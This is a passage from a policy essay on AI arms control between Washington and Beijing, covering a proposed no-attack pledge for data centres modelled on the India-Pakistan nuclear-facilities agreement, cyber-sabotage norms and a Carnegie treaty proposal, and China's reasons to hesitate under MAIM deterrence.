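Washington could start by adopting Mazarr's proposed promise of mutual restraint as a formal doctrine and cooperating with Beijing on dangers both sides fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

India and Pakistan offer a precedent for an agreement not to attack data centres. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites covered, despite fighting in 1999 and 2025. A similar list of data centres would reveal little, since the large ones are already visible in satellite images. But nuclear facilities are few, and India and Pakistan both want to avoid radioactive fallout, which bombing a data centre would not cause.

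An agreement would also have to cover cyber sabotage, which is more likely than bombing. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed on a non-binding norm that states shouldn't damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks in peacetime. Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes a treaty that would prohibit some cyber operations and oblige states to make infrastructure more secure. The treaty wasn't designed for AI, but governments could add AI data centres to the facilities it protects. The duty to improve security may be the more valuable part, because it would help even if the other side cheated.

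China has reason to hesitate before promising not to attack AI projects, because the promise would protect the country in the lead and give up the threat that MAIM relies on. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as advance notice of major training runs or a limit on them. Without such a concession, it might sign while it considered AI an ordinary industry, then ignore the promise if it came to believe that an American project threatened its survival.
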